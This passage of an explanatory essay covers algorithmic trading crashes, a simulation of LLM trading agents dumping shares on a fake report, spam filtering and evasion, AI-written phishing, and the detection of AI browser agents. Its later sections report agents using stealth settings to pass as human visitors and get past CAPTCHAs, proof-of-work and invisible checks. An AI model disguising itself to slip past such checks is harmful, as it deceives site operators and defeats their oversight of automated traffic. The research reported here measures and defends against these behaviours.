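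In a calm market, this moves the price a few thousandths of a second early. When nearly everyone is selling, the buy orders at each price run out sooner, and slower market makers are left holding contracts that have just lost value. They protect themselves by offering to buy less, so the next sale moves the price further. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The CFTC later cut off academic access to the data, so other researchers are unlikely to be able to check the results. The team also could not directly estimate the cost to market makers.

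Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". In 2015, US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. His orders may have added to the pressure on prices, but the fund's sale and the shortage of buyers were already enough to make the market dangerous that afternoon.

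### Crashes too short for people to react to

Most sudden price moves affect a single share and end almost immediately. In a 2013 study, Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 such moves, each shorter than 1.5 seconds. The trades within each move followed one another too quickly for a person to respond between them. The researchers argued that trading on this timescale had entered a new "all-machine phase", in which many small orders from competing programs cause frequent crashes and spikes.

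A single order can make a share price fall suddenly, without any programs reacting to one another. Suppose a share has offers to buy 100 shares at $50.00, 100 at $49.90, 100 at $49.70 and 100 at $49.50. One order to sell 400 shares at any price takes all four offers, and the price falls by 1 per cent in the time the exchange's computer needs to process that order. The record shows several trades at falling prices within an instant, much as it would if several programs had reacted to one another.

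Braun and colleagues studied 5,529 fast moves in S&P 500 shares during 2007 and 2008. One order moved the best available price by at least 0.5 per cent in 57 per cent of the crashes and 60 per cent of the upward spikes. In 40 per cent of crashes and 45 per cent of spikes, one order caused the full 0.8 per cent move that defines an extreme event. Most of these events therefore did not need feedback between machines, and a person could have placed the large order. Gaps in the order book also made a difference. Goldman Sachs shares, whose book had many empty price levels, had 124 such events in 2008, while Apple shares, with a much fuller book, had nine.

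The timestamps in these data were accurate only to one second, so the researchers knew the sequence of trades but not the time between them. They spread the trades evenly across each second and widened the time limit from 1.5 seconds to 2. They recommend repeating the work with timestamps accurate to a thousandth of a second. About four in ten events had no single order that large, and trading programs may have triggered one another in some of those. The evidence weakens the claim of a new all-machine regime without ruling it out, because one cannot infer the cause of a price move from its speed.

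### A fault at Knight Capital

A trading program can also do serious damage when firms' programs are not reacting to one another. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, began using new software for sending orders to exchanges. A technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. On that server, the new orders activated an old function that kept buying and selling because it no longer detected when an order was complete.

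Knight made some 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined the firm $12 million the following year. The agency found that an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then developed the same fault.

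The fund's program in 2010 followed its instructions correctly and became dangerous because of how others traded. Knight's program, by contrast, was broken, and testing it in isolation could have revealed the fault. Knight also bore most of the loss itself, and outside investors had to rescue it within days.

### Forced selling on crypto exchanges in October 2025

Some programs sell because an exchange's rules require it. Many cryptocurrency traders use perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price with no end date. A trader betting on a rise might put up $1,000 to hold a position of $10,000. As *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains, a price fall of roughly 10 per cent wipes out the trader's money, and any further loss could fall on the exchange. The exchange's program therefore closes the position before that happens. This liquidation means selling, which lowers the price and can trigger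 another trader's liquidation.

If liquidations leave a shortfall, exchanges can use auto-deleveraging as a last resort. They close profitable positions and use some of the profits to cover the gap. A trader who correctly bet on a crash can therefore lose part of the winnings because other traders could not pay.

Both mechanisms operated on 10 October 2025, after news about US tariffs. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports of one of the largest liquidation cascades in the history of crypto futures, with auto-deleveraging on several major exchanges. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), one of those exchanges, Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraged about $2.05 billion of positions that day, mainly within about five minutes. Bitcoin, Ether and Solana, three of the most heavily traded coins, fell by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and several thinly traded coins lost more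 than half their value.

Automatic selling made the fall worse but may not have been able to sustain it alone. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the process as "subcritical", meaning that each forced sale triggers, on average, less than one more. The fund's selling program behaves the same way when m is below 11. Such a chain dies out but can still multiply the original shock. For example, if each forced sale led to an average of 0.8 more, every sale caused directly by the news would become five in total.

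Outsiders cannot easily check how the forced sales spread. Binance has stopped publishing its record of individual liquidations, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out. Researchers who rely on its public data have to infer intraday forced sales from changes in trading and in the number of open positions.

### Crashes with AI agents in a simulated market

AI agents have begun to trade as well. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading by September 2026. Many of these agents are slow by high-frequency trading standards because a language model has to read and reason before each order. TradingAgents, one of the published designs that Wang and Saxena examined, took more than four minutes to make a decision.

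Regulators worry more about the agents' similarity than their speed. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents could increase volatility in a crisis if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers, as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported. The Bank had told lawmakers in April that it would test for such herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

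Wang and Saxena tested the idea by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash control of 300 shares in a real company. Each model saw 108 invented market situations three times and could buy, sell or hold. Half the situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw it, and Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

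The researchers also replayed old hoaxes, including a false report about Barack Obama that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini sold in 28 per cent of trials with the original wording, and most of its other answers identified the message as a hoax or mentioned the hack. It sold in 96 per cent when "the President" replaced Obama's name. Gemini probably recognised a famous story from its training data, and this recognition would not help against a new hoax.

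In the next step, a simulated market contained hundreds of agents that followed the decisions recorded from one of the models. Each agent held 300 shares in a company worth $100 a share and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other simulated traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above that. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the fake report caused the price to fall by at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92 per cent of runs, and with 300 or more in every run.

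The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents. In the last two columns there is no fake news, and the shock comes from a large seller.

| Agents in the market | Fake report | Moderate sale | Sale like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
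| Any of the three, with an automatic freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Luna's agents sold on bad news but ignored falling prices, so they could start a crash but did not deepen one. DeepSeek's agents also sold after large falls if they were already losing money, which almost doubled the fall shown in the last column. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9 per cent. A mixture of the three models limited the fall to 12.8 per cent. Giving each agent its own decision time, between one and ten minutes, also helped. With 400 such agents, the fake report caused a crash in 13 per cent of runs, but with 600 that share rose back to 97 per cent.

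Stop-losses, a familiar safety measure, made matters much worse. When each agent had a stop-loss that sold its shares after a 3 per cent loss, 400 of 450 shocks cut the price by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, as liquidations do on a crypto exchange. A limit that stopped a losing agent from trading, without selling its shares, did not have this effect. The freeze in the table worked even better, because it blocked new orders after a sharp fall without waiting for a model's output.

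None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes such a freeze. Seven have published code, and none of those enforces a stop-loss or a limit on holdings outside the model. These seven are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker, so commercial products built on them may add such protections. The pause that US exchanges introduced after 2010 did not help with the fake report either. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and in the simulation that average fell along with the price, so the pause did not start in any of 300 runs.

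The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the size of the market. The simulated share was so thinly traded that selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. In a market ten times as deep, it took about 3,000 agents to make a crash nearly certain. The experiment also left out high-frequency traders, who might have bought the cheap shares or, as in 2010, sold ahead of everyone else. All the agents owned the same share, while real customers would own many different ones. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) thinks firms will mostly use agents under human supervision and within fixed limits in the near term, which would also make such a crash less likely.

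Nobody appears to have publicly traced a real crash to language-model agents. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee's warning of November 2026, which Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), was still about what agents could do. But a real case might be hard to recognise. US markets did not mark which orders came from programs when Braun and colleagues wrote in 2018. The 2010 records that Kirilenko and colleagues used identified the accounts behind each trade, but not the software that made the decision.

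## Spam and the filters that learn to catch it

Spam filters work more slowly than trading programs, but their mistakes are harder to see. A market crash leaves a record of every trade, whereas someone may never learn that a filter blocked an email sent to them. Spam is unwanted bulk email, usually sent to sell something or cheat the recipient. Phishing is fraud in which the sender tries to get passwords or money by posing as someone the recipient trusts.

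The earliest filters used handwritten lists of forbidden words and senders. In the early 2000s, many filters began to learn from messages that users had sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The programmer Paul Graham helped popularise this method with his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*.

### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

A Bayesian filter counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail. When a message arrives with the words w₁ to wₙ, the filter calculates the odds that it is spam:

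P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × P(w₁ | spam) / P(w₁ | legitimate) × … × P(wₙ | spam) / P(wₙ | legitimate).

The first factor on the right reflects how common spam is. Each of the others shows how much more often a word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. Suppose the message is "Claim your prize by Thursday" and half of all mail is spam, so the first factor is 1. The frequencies in the table are invented.

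| Word | Share of spam with this word | Share of legitimate mail with this word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| your | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| prize | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| by | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Thursday | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 16 to 1 that the message is spam, or a probability of about 94 per cent. "Thursday" lowers the odds because people mention weekdays when they make real appointments.

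This version is called naive Bayes because it treats every word as separate evidence. But "claim" and "prize" often appear together, so counting both exaggerates the odds that a message is spam. The filter can still sort most mail correctly, since it only has to put each message on the right side of a threshold.

### Where to set the threshold

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) derived the threshold from the penalty for each kind of mistake. In their experiments, a correct decision earned 1 point and letting a spam message through lost 1 point. If blocking a legitimate message loses 10 points, the filter does better by blocking whenever the odds that a message is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5. The prize message, with odds of 16, goes to the junk folder. If blocking a legitimate message loses 100 points, the threshold rises to 50.5 and the same message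 reaches the inbox.

The researchers tried three thresholds on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones.

| Cost of blocking a legitimate message | Odds needed to block | Spam let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5.5 | 94 | 2 |
| 100 points | 50.5 | 124 | 1 |
| 1,000 points | 500.5 | 165 | 1 |

Going from the lowest threshold to the highest saved one legitimate message and let through 71 more spam messages.

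Even an error rate as low as two in 2,412 messages would affect a lot of mail at a large provider. Google said in 2015 that less than 0.05 per cent of wanted mail ended up in Gmail's spam folder. If a provider with a billion users received 10 billion legitimate messages and 10 billion spam messages a day, an error rate of 0.05 per cent would hide 5 million legitimate messages every day. A user who gets ten legitimate messages a day would lose one about every 200 days, too seldom to notice a pattern. Searching the junk mail would be tedious, because it would contain about 2,000 spam messages for each legitimate one.

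Providers prefer to advertise how much spam they stop. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites reports that Gmail and Yahoo block 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malicious software. At the invented provider, that rate would still leave 10 million spam messages a day in inboxes.

### Why a filter gets worse with age

Spammers can lower a message's score without changing what it sells. Suppose they add "agenda," which is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, to the prize message. The odds that it is spam fall from 16 to 1.6, and the message gets through. Spammers have also broken up suspicious words with punctuation, swapped them for synonyms, and made every copy of a message slightly different. When users report the new versions, the filter learns to catch them and the spammers change the text again.

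A filter trained on past spam becomes less accurate partly because its success leads spammers to change their messages. Ordinary differences in language seem to matter much less. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a filter on the linguists' mail and tested it on another collection, in which the legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs, it did only slightly worse. In their experiments, deliberate changes meant to evade the filter hurt its performance far more.

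Dalvi and colleagues gave the first formal account of this contest, as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer gains points when a message gets through and loses points for changing it. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the message below the filter's threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. In one version, getting through earned 20 points and each added word lost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the spammer made these changes and all of them afterward.

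The researchers then built a filter that took the spammer's strategy into account. For a message x′, it estimates how likely a spammer is to send exactly that text by adding up every original that the spammer would have turned into it:

P(x′ after disguise | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would change into x′.

The improved filter treats a harmless-looking message as suspicious if it matches what a spammer would produce by adding the useful words that take the least effort. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. The false positives disappeared because a spammer would seldom send an obviously suspicious message without disguising it, so an undisguised one was more likely to be legitimate. The improved filter missed more spam when the spammer used synonyms, 164 messages, but the ordinary filter missed 408.

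When the spammer and the filter kept taking turns, the game never stabilized. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, and the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words, which made them look innocent again, and reused them a round later. With the highest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

The model assumes that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called this unrealistic and studied how an attacker could test a filter to learn enough to evade it. They found efficient ways to do this for simple filters that add up a score for each feature of a message. Secrecy therefore slows spammers down but may not stop them, especially if they can open accounts with the same provider and see which of their own messages arrive.

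Old training data have become a bigger problem for spam filters now that language models write some of the mail. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, cite an experiment in which conventional filters trained on old collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on phishing messages from a language model.

### What spammers earned and what everyone else paid

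For years, nobody outside the business knew how many people bought anything from spam. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's operators used some infected machines to relay instructions to the ones that sent spam. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the outgoing spam to lead to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy.

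Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages with the altered links. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million. The links brought 10,522 visits, not counting the automated visitors that made most of the requests to the site. Only 28 visitors tried to pay, or one for every 12.5 million messages Storm tried to send. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88, but the site showed them an error page instead of taking their money.

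That is about $7.86 for every million messages. Spammers usually received around half of each sale as commission, or about $3.93 per million. Hiring someone to send the messages reportedly cost a little under $80 per million, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The researchers controlled only about 1.5 per cent of the network, and estimated that the whole campaign would bring in about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. They also warned against applying their figures to other kinds of spam.

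With margins this thin, a defender could hurt spammers by raising their costs. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, traced the companies behind the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

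Spammers could buy a new web address for less than a dollar and move a site to another server almost at once. Finding a bank that would accept card payments for them took days or weeks, and few banks were willing. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods advertised by the spam in the study. Spammers could respond to a better filter by rewriting their messages, but if they lost their bank they would be unable to collect money from any of their customers.

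Discover's *how to stop spammers* reported the researchers' suggestion that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that one bank's parent company soon dropped the customer in question. The article also noted that much spam did not sell goods directly, so cutting off card payments could not end it.

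In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, including wasted time and spending on servers and filters. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in roughly $200 million a year worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 that other people lost.

The business these three studies describe has since become much less important. The most costly email crime today is business email fraud, in which someone poses as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to transfer money. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite 21,489 complaints to the FBI in 2023, with losses of $2.9 billion. That is about $135,000 per complaint, compared with an average order of just under $100 at the fake pharmacy. The victim sends the money by bank transfer, so the fraudster doesn't need a bank that accepts card payments,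 and a few successes can pay for a lot of effort.

### How legitimate mail gets lost

Mail providers judge the sender as well as the text. A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have recently sent spam, and many mail servers refuse all mail from those addresses. Kanich and colleagues found 81 per cent of Storm's active spam-sending computers on one such list. Most were listed before the researchers saw them receive instructions, and half of the rest were added within about an hour and a half.

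Such speed leaves little time to check who else uses an address. One address in the Storm data belonged to an academic network in North Carolina and had 19 infected computers behind it. Blocking it would also stop mail from any uninfected computer that sent through the same address. Some blocklist operators also list neighbouring addresses to pressure a hosting company that tolerates spammers. People using those addresses may then have to persuade the hosting company, the list's operator or each mail provider to let them send again.

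Filtering also causes political disputes. Researchers at North Carolina State University set up email accounts before the 2020 US election and signed up for candidates' mailings. Gmail put a much larger share of Republican than Democratic messages in the spam folder, while Outlook and Yahoo did the reverse by a smaller margin. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022. Google denied filtering by party, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023 and an amended version in 2024. In August 2025, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to Google's parent company about the same complaint.

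A filter that learns from users' reports could produce such a gap without anyone intending it, for example if one party's campaigns wrote more often to people who had not signed up. Outsiders cannot easily check this explanation, because providers keep their filters secret.

Email's design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a fraudster can pose as somebody's bank. Three sender authentication standards now make this harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered the message. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to match the domain in the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner ask providers to reject messages that fail.

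Gmail's sender rules require SPF, DKIM and DMARC from anyone who sends its users more than about 5,000 messages a day, and at least SPF or DKIM from everyone else. A small charity may have to configure both a newsletter service and a donation system that send mail in its name. Spammers can also meet the requirements by registering a domain and authenticating their own mail, because the standards verify which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest.

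In April 2014, Yahoo asked other providers to reject any message from a Yahoo address that failed the DMARC check, to stop spammers from forging its users' addresses. Discussion lists resend members' messages from their own servers, often with an altered subject line, so legitimate posts from Yahoo users also failed the check. Other members' providers rejected these posts, and some list programs wrongly classified those members' addresses as dead and removed people who had nothing to do with Yahoo.

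### Whether the race escalated

Spam's share of email has fallen since its peak. The security company Kaspersky put it at about 82 per cent in 2010, 55 per cent in 2015 and 47 per cent in 2024. Most of the fall came in the first five years, when police and technology companies shut down several large botnets, and the share has since stayed near half. These figures are based on the mail that one company sees, and the share can also fall because people send more legitimate messages. Still, they do not suggest that the volume of spam is growing out of control.

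The share can stay stable while both sides put in more effort. Kanich and colleagues describe how blocklists led spammers to build large botnets, and how text filters led them to vary each message and send more of them. More recently, the main change has been who writes the messages.

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) measured this change with researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. Their paper, *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, covers unwanted and malicious mail from February 2022 to April 2025. No one can tell for certain whether a program wrote a particular message, so they had to estimate how often their detectors were wrong.

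They used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. As Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains, they assumed that people had written the earlier messages. If a detector attributed one of these to AI, it was probably a false positive. Suppose a detector flags 3 per cent of the old messages and 50 per cent of the new ones. If f is the first share and q the second, the true share of AI-written mail is at least

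(q − f)/(1 − f) = (0.50 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03), or about 48 per cent.

The true share is higher if the detector also misses some AI-written messages. The researchers themselves estimated that in April 2025 AI wrote at least 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email fraud.

The method depends on people still writing as they did in 2022. If they have picked up habits from language models, the detectors may now produce more false positives than they did on the old mail. The sample also includes only messages that Barracuda had identified as unwanted or malicious, so it leaves out any that got past the company's filters.

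Barracuda attributes the gap between the two percentages to the precision that business fraud requires. A fraudster writing to one senior person about one payment gains little from producing text in bulk, while spammers need many versions of the same message. Some of the AI-written spam was reworded copies, apparently to test which wording got past filters and attracted the most clicks. AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but were not noticeably more urgent. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors, as saying, "This isn't something to panic over—yet."

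Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite a much higher estimate from an industry report, which found signs of AI in 82.6 per cent of phishing emails. That figure covers a different kind of mail, and "signs of AI" could include a message that a person wrote and a program corrected.

The gap for targeted fraud may not last. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) explained that attackers used to choose between cheap mass mailings that seldom worked and personal messages that worked better but took time to write. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), a program searched the web for information about 7,700 participants and wrote to each of them. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, at very little cost per person. Generic messages did no better when a language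 model wrote them, so the advantage came from the personal details.

### Language models as filters

Defenders can use language models too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) examines whether the models mainly help attackers or help both sides equally, in which case defences might keep up. Tests of filters so far have had mixed results.

Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing messages, written by an OpenAI model, to accounts at three email providers. Yahoo let 10 per cent through, Gmail 86 per cent and Outlook 96 per cent. But Yahoo also marked 58 to 66 per cent of legitimate AI-written messages as spam, while Outlook delivered all the legitimate ones. The filters performed far worse than the 99.9 per cent block rate that providers report, probably because a few test messages lack the other clues of a mass mailing, such as an infected computer or thousands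 of near-identical copies. When other researchers studied the Storm botnet in 2008, less than 0.01 per cent of its pharmacy spam reached the inboxes of their Gmail test accounts.

Toth and colleagues used language models as the filter. In the 2026 version of their study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older open model Qwen 2.5 72B sorted 23,100 messages into phishing, spam and legitimate mail. Most of the messages were rewritten versions of 3,300 originals. Given only the subject and text, Gemini mistook 33 phishing messages for legitimate mail, and Qwen mistook 1,190. But Gemini also labelled 398 legitimate messages as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen.

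Adding the sender's address, links and attachment names cut Gemini's false alarms to 215. Even if all 23,100 messages had been legitimate, the error rate would be 0.9 per cent, about 18 times the limit Google gave for Gmail in 2015. A provider could not let such a model block mail on its own, but could use one to recheck suspicious messages.

Both models recognised only 19 to 29 per cent of ordinary spam and called most of the rest legitimate. The extra information made their results worse, perhaps because a real company's address and links make an unwanted advertisement look respectable. Whether an advertisement is spam also depends on whether the recipient wanted it, which may not be clear from the text alone.

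Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the data. With the extra information, Gemini consistently classed one supposed phishing message as legitimate. The researchers found that the message, which came from an old public collection of phishing emails, was a real enquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

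## Bots that pass as people, and the systems that look for them

A website has to decide within moments whether to let a visitor in, and a customer it turns away by mistake may never come back. A mail provider has more room for error, because it can put a doubtful message in the junk folder, where the recipient may still find it. Most websites welcome search engines' bots but try to keep out those that test stolen passwords or copy a shop's whole price list. Because these bots try to look like customers, sites use several layers of checks, usually starting with those that need the least computing.

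### Names and addresses

Browsers and most bots send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, with each request. A site can refuse requests that carry names it doesn't want. It can also publish a file, robots.txt, that lists the pages bots should not visit. But a bot's owner can put any name in the string, and nothing forces a bot to obey the file.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tried these and stronger defences on test websites. They sent 12 tools to the sites in January and February 2026. Six were AI agents, three were simple programs that fetch pages, and three controlled a real browser from a script. Robots.txt stopped only one, a page-fetching program that obeys such files by default.

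The next clue is the visitor's internet address. Shared lists flag addresses with a bad record, as they do for spam, and requests from data centres look suspicious because few people browse from one. This clue is weaker when bots use other people's household connections, which some companies sell access to. The cloud version of an agent called BrowserUse arrived from 35 different networks, and a reputation service classed only 2 per cent of the agent's addresses as data centres. An agent that runs on its user's own computer already has the user's address.

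An obvious bot can also get past a blocker if its network address has a good reputation. Cloudflare's free bot blocker let in simple page-fetching programs that were labeled with their real names, probably because the researchers ran them from a university.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting means identifying a visitor's software from the traces left by its browser, network connection and behaviour. Before a page loads, the browser sets up an encrypted connection by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. A program that identifies itself as Chrome but sends another program's list is probably not Chrome. Once the page opens, a script can read the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Many machines share each detail, but the combination can be almost unique.

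Fayolle and colleagues trained a program to recognise the visitor from these traces, using 1,370 visits. It was right 60 per cent of the time with the network address and provider, 45 per cent with the encryption list, 93 per cent with the browser's details, and 99 per cent with everything combined.

Agents in the cloud were easiest to recognise, because they run on standard machines. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported the same unusual screen size and 13 processor cores. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to recognise, because they often use the user's copy of Chrome. Some agents have "stealth" settings that change the details they report, but the changes can produce combinations that no real browser has. One agent's stealth version failed two checks that its ordinary version had passed.

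The researchers made the human visits in this experiment themselves, from two Linux machines. The 99 per cent figure therefore reflects how the tools differed from one another and from those two machines. It doesn't measure how often a shop's real customers, with thousands of different devices, would look like bots.

### Mouse movements and typing

Behaviour is harder to fake than a name, at least for now. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post. Seven AI agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made another 546. The site recorded 418 details of each visitor's browser and 50 of their behaviour.

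With all seven agents, the pointer jumped straight to whatever they clicked instead of moving across the page. Four agents normally filled in a text box all at once, and the other three left average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. The students typed much more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before letting go of the previous one.

Wang and colleagues scored their detector from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it put every visit in the right group. It scored 0.82 using browser details alone, 0.999 using behaviour alone, and 1 using both. It needed about a minute of activity to do its best, so it could not make the decision as soon as a visitor arrived. On a task it had not seen in training, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, and at least 0.93 when browser details were added.

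A detector with a perfect test score may still mistake many people for bots. The researchers tested the detector on a fifth of the visits, which would include about 109 by people. A detector that makes no mistakes on 109 human visits could still have an error rate of nearly 3 per cent. On a site with a million human visits a day, that rate would produce almost 30,000 false positives daily. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same few students made all the human visits.

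The agents also did not try to hide. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which developers make agents behave more like people and detectors have to look for subtler differences.

Companies already advertise tools for detecting AI agents that pass as people. Resemble AI said in October 2026 that its product caught at least 98.8 per cent of disguised agents, while six widely used tools caught between 3.1 and 14.8 per cent. But Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, pointed out that the company had not published the number of visits or how often its product mistook a person for an agent. That error rate matters because a detector could catch every agent simply by labelling every visitor as one.

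### Puzzles, and the time people spend on them

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. At first, visitors had to read distorted letters, and in later versions they had to find traffic lights or buses in photographs. As programs got better at recognising text and images, the tests became harder for people too. Bot owners can also pay workers to solve them.

By 2023, bots had the advantage on several common CAPTCHAs. Searles and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of bots in earlier research. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got 50 to 84 per cent right, while the best bots took less than a second and got nearly all of them right. The gap was smaller on Google's picture grids, where people took 15 to 26 seconds and got 81 per cent right, and bots took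 about 17 seconds and got 85 per cent right. The bots had not faced the same tests under the same conditions, so small differences mean little.

Estimates of the time people spend on CAPTCHAs vary widely. A second Irvine study put the total for Google's reCAPTCHA at 819 million hours over 13 years, or about 20 years of human time a day. Cloudflare, which was promoting a replacement for CAPTCHAs, estimated in 2021 that people spent 500 years a day on them, assuming that each of 4.6 billion internet users solved one every ten days and took 32 seconds. The Irvine figure covers only one company's product, which often asks for a single click. Both estimates rest on a guess about how many tests people see.

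Many sites have replaced puzzles with invisible checks. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile examine the visitor's browser and behaviour in the background, so they depend on the same traces that fingerprinting uses.

### Making visitors do a calculation

Proof of work makes every visitor's browser do some computation, whether the visitor is a person or a bot. The site sends a random text, and the browser has to find a number that, when added to the text, gives a hash starting with k zeros in binary. The browser can only find one by trying numbers until one works. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so it takes 2ᵏ tries on average.

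If k is 16, that is 65,536 tries. A computer that makes a million tries a second finishes in 0.07 seconds, too quickly for its owner to notice. A bot that collects a million pages and solves a new problem for each needs about 18 hours on one processor, which costs roughly a dollar to rent. Raising k to 23 multiplies the work by 128. The bot's owner now pays about $130, but someone with an old phone that runs at a tenth of the speed waits 84 seconds for a page.

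An AI agent's owner would hardly notice the lower cost, because running the language model costs far more. All six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past Anubis, a free proof-of-work program. Anubis did stop the simple page-fetching programs, which can't run the script that does the calculation.

| Tool | reCAPTCHA v3 (invisible check) | Prosopo (CAPTCHA) | Anubis (proof of work) | Turnstile (invisible check) |
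|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a page-fetching program | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Playwright, a scripted browser | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |
| Skyvern, an AI agent | Blocked | Timed out | Passed | Passed |
| BrowserUse on a local computer | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
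| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The last two agents passed every defence in the experiment, including combinations. Fayolle and colleagues could still recognise both from their fingerprints afterwards, so the defences had missed available clues.

### How much traffic is automated

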